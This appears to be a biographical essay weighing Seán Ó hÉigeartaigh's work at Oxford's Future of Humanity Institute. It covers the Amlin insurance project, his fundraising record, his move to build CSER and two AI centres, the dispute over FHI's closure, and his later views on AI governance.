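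Sandberg believes the collaboration with Amlin was the Oxford philosophy department's first with industry. He dates Amlin's funding from 2013, while MS Amlin's *Computer models* says the joint work began at the start of 2014. Both could be right if the two sides agreed on the funding before the work began. In December 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the collaboration as already under way.

### Was it a distraction?

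That month, people on LessWrong were discussing which organisations to support, and one donor took the insurance project as a sign that FHI was struggling to survive financially. Another obvious objection to the project was that FHI existed to study threats to humanity's future, and its researchers were now spending time on the insurance market. Armstrong, one of FHI's first AI safety researchers, wrote a paper with Sandberg and Beckstead on how to define systemic risk.

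Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted much of this in his reply. A grant had ended, FHI had failed to replace it, and it was relying heavily on the insurance money to keep important researchers and core staff. Some staff time was going to systemic risk. But he argued that FHI could still do more research on existential risk with the project than without it, and that he might later be able to move people off the insurance work. He added that Amlin's money would not otherwise have gone to another group working on existential risk, and joked that he liked taking money from the kind of company that sponsors rugby teams. He also argued that good research on a more ordinary risk would give FHI academic credibility and introduce its stranger ideas to influential people.

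He mentioned this exchange again in the comments on *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money*, a LessWrong appeal from September 2014. He recalled explaining why FHI took on outside projects less related to existential risk, and offered to report on CSER's finances next.

His strongest argument is about keeping staff. A year earlier, FHI had been paying Armstrong and Sandberg from spare funds, and if the alternative was losing them, having them work partly on insurance was clearly better. He was also right that the money was new, since an insurer was unlikely to give £0.9 million to a charity concerned with the risks of superintelligence.

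The benefit to FHI's reputation is much harder to judge. Ian Goldin, the Oxford Martin School's director, praised the work in the School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models*, but the School was a partner in the research. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also hoped that success would bring substantial further funding from the same field. FHI instead handed the research over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute, and Sandberg connects the later rise in FHI's income with the success of *Superintelligence*.

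Sandberg, who worked on the white paper, calls the project useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". The link was an argument he had made in 2010 with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, that when experts calculate a tiny chance of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger. The white paper applies this argument to nuclear power, where designers aimed for about one meltdown per million reactor-years, but three major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years suggest a rate of about 200 per million. People assessing existential risks face the same difficulty, with even less experience to correct them. FHI could have studied this without designing a scorecard for insurers, and probably would have if it had been given £0.9 million in unrestricted funding.

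### The Global Priorities Project

Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped set up the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. The project studied how governments should choose between policies and deal with unprecedented risks from technology.

The idea came partly from meetings with people in the British government. William MacAskill, a founder of the Centre, explains in *Where I'm giving and why* that the Centre wanted to turn its own and FHI's ideas into documents that policymakers could use, and was hiring an Oxford academic to help. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, which he wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, was a document of this kind.

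It is less clear who did what. Ó hÉigeartaigh includes the project in the same list as the Amlin collaboration, so he might have led it or been one of several people involved. Sandberg describes how the project emerged but names no founder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on the policy brief makes his involvement easy to believe, but the claim that it was central comes from him.

### His fundraising record

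Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his curriculum vitae that he increased FHI's staff from five to sixteen full-time people between 2011 and 2015. FHI did grow, but the final number is uncertain. The budget he described to Beckstead in April 2014 paid for only twelve people, and the sixteen in Beckstead's notes include associates and regular collaborators. FHI may have hired four more people in the following year, when it had a new grant for research on population ethics, or he may have counted some associates as staff.

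He also says he more than doubled the annual budget. If the budget was about £700,000 in 2014, it must have been under £350,000 when he arrived for this to be true. That is plausible, since the Martin School's first grants averaged less than £200,000 a year, but FHI had other income and there is no 2011 total to check the claim against. Much of the increase came from the £1.2 million for the future technology programme. FHI secured that money in 2011, before he moved into fundraising, and it probably paid his salary. He can take more credit for the Amlin money.

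His largest claim, in a curriculum vitae written after his move to Cambridge, is that from January 2013 he led successful bids worth more than £6 million. This can't all have been for FHI, whose main sources gave it only about £4.2 million in eleven years. The curriculum vitae lists four current grants worth £3.9 million, on all of which he was a co-investigator. They were mostly for work at Cambridge and included £1 million for a centre on AI policy shared with Oxford. Adding Amlin's £0.9 million brings the sum to £4.8 million, which leaves at least £1.2 million that he doesn't itemise. His figure may well be correct, but Amlin's is the only large grant for FHI alone that anyone can trace to his efforts.

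## The move to Cambridge and later judgements of the Oxford years

Most of the grants on Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV were for work at Cambridge, where he had a second job well before he left Oxford. Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had started CSER there in 2012. All three had other full-time jobs, so they needed someone to turn it into a working research centre.

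### Building CSER

He began helping the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2013. An early biography from the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment lists this work, which it calls "consultant management", last among his duties, after his FHI projects. According to Beckstead's notes, in April 2014 he was increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80%. Sandberg jokes that nobody else could work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. He became CSER's executive director in October 2014, six months before his Oxford post ended.

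CSER had very little money. Tallinn gave £60,000 to start it, which paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some travel, a website and workshops. Another £24,000 let him move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. CSER had also been promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but it needed another £20,000 a year to hire one postdoctoral researcher.

The founders had hoped to start on a much larger scale. They had asked the European Research Council for about £5 million to fund a full-time director, eight or nine researchers and support staff. The council nearly approved the bid but turned it down. CSER then prepared a £1.5 million application to a foundation, enough to fund about four researchers for three years. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the centre needed at least two researchers, because hiring only one would be a poor test of whether it could succeed.

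CSER got its funding, and the OECD's biography of Ó hÉigeartaigh credits him with securing it, recruiting the centre's researchers and taking CSER "from concept to physical centre". People usually supply their own biographies for such pages, but Sandberg also calls him "instrumental in making it real".

### A reluctant director

Ó hÉigeartaigh described the move less cheerfully in April 2024, writing as Sean_o_h on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said he had taken the CSER job "somewhat reluctantly at Nick's encouragement". He wrote that he was nowhere near being a professor, while CSER already had a board of senior professors, most of whom had little to do with the field and saw things quite differently. The founder he agreed with most had chosen to stay out of running the centre.

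In 2015 he realised how much this might limit his influence over CSER's ideas and strategy, and talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him that he could do the most good by staying. Bostrom had been able to build FHI around his own interests, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh had to carry out a plan in which he was one voice among many. He now thinks that if he had wanted to pursue his own vision, he should have continued with research, become a professor and started something smaller a little later.

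Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote this in reply to a critic of CSER, so he had a reason to play down his control over the centre. But Beckstead's notes from ten years earlier support what he says about his rank. Beckstead called him CSER's project manager and wrote that CSER expected Price to be director for the first three years while it looked for someone permanent. Only Ó hÉigeartaigh's own word supports his account of the conversations with Bostrom.

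In the forum thread about Sandberg's final report, he wrote that FHI had praised its managers and support staff for working "stupidly hard/long" instead of fixing what was wrong. This bothered him and was also part of why he left Oxford. He believed that FHI could still have fixed the problem while he was there.

### Two centres for AI

CSER worked on many kinds of catastrophe, but Ó hÉigeartaigh soon helped set up two centres that worked only on AI. The Strategic AI Research Centre was a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge on AI policy. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was much larger, with a £10 million grant and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre dates his work on the Strategic AI Research Centre to 2015 and his work on the Leverhulme Centre itself to 2015 and 2016. Sandberg says that both centres started in 2016,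 which is consistent with those dates if the planning took some months.

His biographies say that he "co-developed" the two centres, which could mean anything from leading the bids to joining the discussions. Sandberg mentions both centres as part of FHI's growing work on AI but doesn't say who created them.

FHI started its AI governance programme in 2017, when Allan Dafoe came to run it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left two years earlier and was already working on AI policy at Cambridge. By 2017 FHI had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to put the solution into practice. Dafoe's team became the largest at FHI and left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

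He now directs a programme shared between CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. It is one of several at the Leverhulme Centre, where much of the research concerns ethics and the humanities. When someone counted 25 full-time posts there as AI governance, he replied that perhaps a quarter dealt with governing the most powerful systems.

### The dispute over FHI's closure

The Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In his report, Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account, even though both the funder and the university had approved it.

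Carrick Flynn, who had dealt with those emails, wrote on the forum two days after the closure that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed. Another user had asked whether jealousy, fear for Oxford's reputation, a greedy bureaucracy or "garden variety incompetence" could explain the university's behaviour. He replied on 20 April that he would expect the biggest single cause to have been Bostrom's garden-variety incompetence in managing relations with the Faculty.

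He later admitted that this was blunter than his usual style. He had turned the other user's phrase around because he was annoyed that people were considering only explanations in which Oxford was at fault. He still thought the claim was reasonable.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that FHI was a success because Bostrom had not compromised. He could think of no similar institute that had stayed independent for so long, and said others had become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He thought CSER and the Leverhulme Centre had done more harm than good and wished they didn't exist. He believed that the university had bullied FHI, and that FHI should have threatened to leave or refused to give way, even if that meant closing sooner.

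Habryka acknowledged relying mostly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's online comments and on what had happened to FHI. Other users complained that he gave no evidence for his attack on the Cambridge centres. He pointed to an assessment he had written years before, some of which he no longer believed, and said he had no duty to document every opinion. Readers therefore have no way to judge the charge, though his rule may be fair for conversation.

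Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom had been right to protect FHI's intellectual independence, and said he might not have had the courage to do so himself. But he thought Habryka was failing to separate that independence from following the university's procedures and staying on good terms with its staff. He argued that it makes sense for people with strange ideas to be easy to deal with in other ways. Bostrom instead fought over matters as small as fonts and expensive cups. These fights took up both sides' time and used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important disagreements.

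He thought Oxford's administration had behaved very badly at times, and that by the end each side interpreted everything the other did in the worst way. But he also thought Oxford was about as bureaucratic as anyone should expect of such an old and large institution, and Bostrom had chosen to be there and had gained from its reputation.

The main question is whether FHI could have compromised on paperwork without compromising on its ideas, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's time there suggests that it could. Bostrom finished *Superintelligence*, a bold book, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was holding monthly meetings with the Faculty's head of administration. But FHI was much smaller then, and later staff may have had a harder job.

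Flynn was one of those later staff, and part of the team that launched the AI governance programme in 2017. He too had to manage relations with the Faculty, which he compared to being caught between two belt grinders. He said he would divide the blame differently, but that people should take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously, even against his own three and a half years of experience. He called Ó hÉigeartaigh "one of the under-sung heroes who helped build FHI and kept it alive". This is the best outside support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of his work with the Faculty, because Flynn disagreed with him about the closure.

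There is no real doubt about who wrote the forum comments. The tribute to Ó hÉigeartaigh is on Flynn's forum profile, *All of carrickflynn's Comments + Replies*, with a reply under Habryka's name. The Sean_o_h profile gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's job at Cambridge, and Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes one of that profile's comments under Ó hÉigeartaigh's full name.

Habryka partly changed his mind after reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's replies and talking privately to other people from FHI. He became more sympathetic to the view that some people were rewriting history to make the university a bogeyman. He also accepted that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had hurt both sides. He did not withdraw what he had said about CSER.

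Sandberg complains about the Faculty in his report, but he also admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and didn't adapt its informal way of working well enough as it grew. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders", which is a fair description of what Ó hÉigeartaigh had been.

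### How far was Bostrom to blame?

Ough's reporting further supports his view. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the Faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back by about a year. Another young institute under the same Faculty, the Global Priorities Institute, outlasted FHI, though its work was more conventional.

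There were other causes. Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also outgrown the department it belonged to, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Several former staff said that relations got worse when the Faculty got a new chair in 2018. The restrictions forced one researcher to drop plans to expand a Covid forecasting project, because it would have been too difficult for the university to accept the money.

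In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, Oxford told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The controversy can't have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years before he apologised.

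Bostrom's neglect of the Faculty was probably an important cause of FHI's end, but it is much harder to say whether it was the largest. Ó hÉigeartaigh left five years before the freeze, although he says he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022. Bostrom blames the Faculty's rigid rules and wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Oxford gave Ough only a general statement about reviewing its research structures, and the Faculty's chair declined an interview.

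### His views in 2025 and 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh has become more wary of the companies that build AI. In 2020 he co-wrote a report on trustworthy AI with researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere. Some people at OpenAI had supported independent oversight and whistleblower protection, which made him trust the company more. He later learned that its leaders had meanwhile been adding contract terms that could take away the shares of departing employees who criticised it. He now thinks academics like him probably made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was.

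He made this point in a criticism of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. When he followed the links from one of its videos, three of the first five jobs he saw were at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. He thinks it is possible to do good inside such a company, but he expects it to take skill and experience. He wants 80,000 Hours to flag these jobs as high-risk. He also believes the flow of talent to companies has weakened universities, which could otherwise have provided independent criticism and advice to governments.

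Much of the work he wants more of is dull, such as sitting on the committees that write technical standards. Writing as Sean_o_h, he said that large companies pay people to do this, while academics and campaigners fit it in alongside everything else. He has served on working groups for the OECD and other international bodies, where he keeps meeting the same exhausted people. He thinks people with time to draft proposals and follow them up between meetings can make a huge difference, but that funders get excited more easily about flashy work.

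He also follows Chinese policy closely. When China published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025, he pointed forum readers to its section on safety, which calls for risk assessments, testing and information sharing about threats.

### What Oxford contributed

In his 2024 comments, Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bostrom with influencing his decisions to go to CSER and to stay there. He doesn't trace any of his ideas about governing AI to Oxford. Oxford's clearest effect on his later work was that it gave him, a geneticist, his first job in the field and introduced him to the person who sent him to Cambridge.

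FHI was a partner in the strategic AI centre, and people from the two universities kept writing together. Haydn Belfield, who co-chairs a project on the global politics of AI in Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme, co-wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with Toby Ord and others from FHI. These links show that the groups stayed in contact, but not that Oxford's ideas set the direction at Cambridge.

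His Oxford publications contain only a little of his present programme. The 2014 policy brief had only one measure specific to AI, and the paper on AI predictions was about forecasting. The geoengineering case study comes closer, with its point that AI would cross borders. In 2020 he co-wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, on how countries with different values and little trust in each other might still work together. That work could well have grown out of the case study's point about borders. But he wrote the case study with a Cambridge colleague when he was already working mostly for CSER, so it can't be credited entirely to Oxford.

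A link between FHI's work on AI races and his own is more speculative. In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams neglect safety to finish first. Five years later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, the director of the Leverhulme Centre, warned that merely talking about an AI race could encourage such neglect. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked alongside Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and very probably knew their model. But people had worried about arms races long before 2013, and the later paper is about rhetoric, which is not part of the model.

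Oxford may have affected how he works more than what he thinks. He mended relations with the Faculty through regular meetings, and he now argues that AI governance needs more people who will attend committees and do the follow-up work. The two approaches are strikingly similar, though he may already have worked this way before he arrived.
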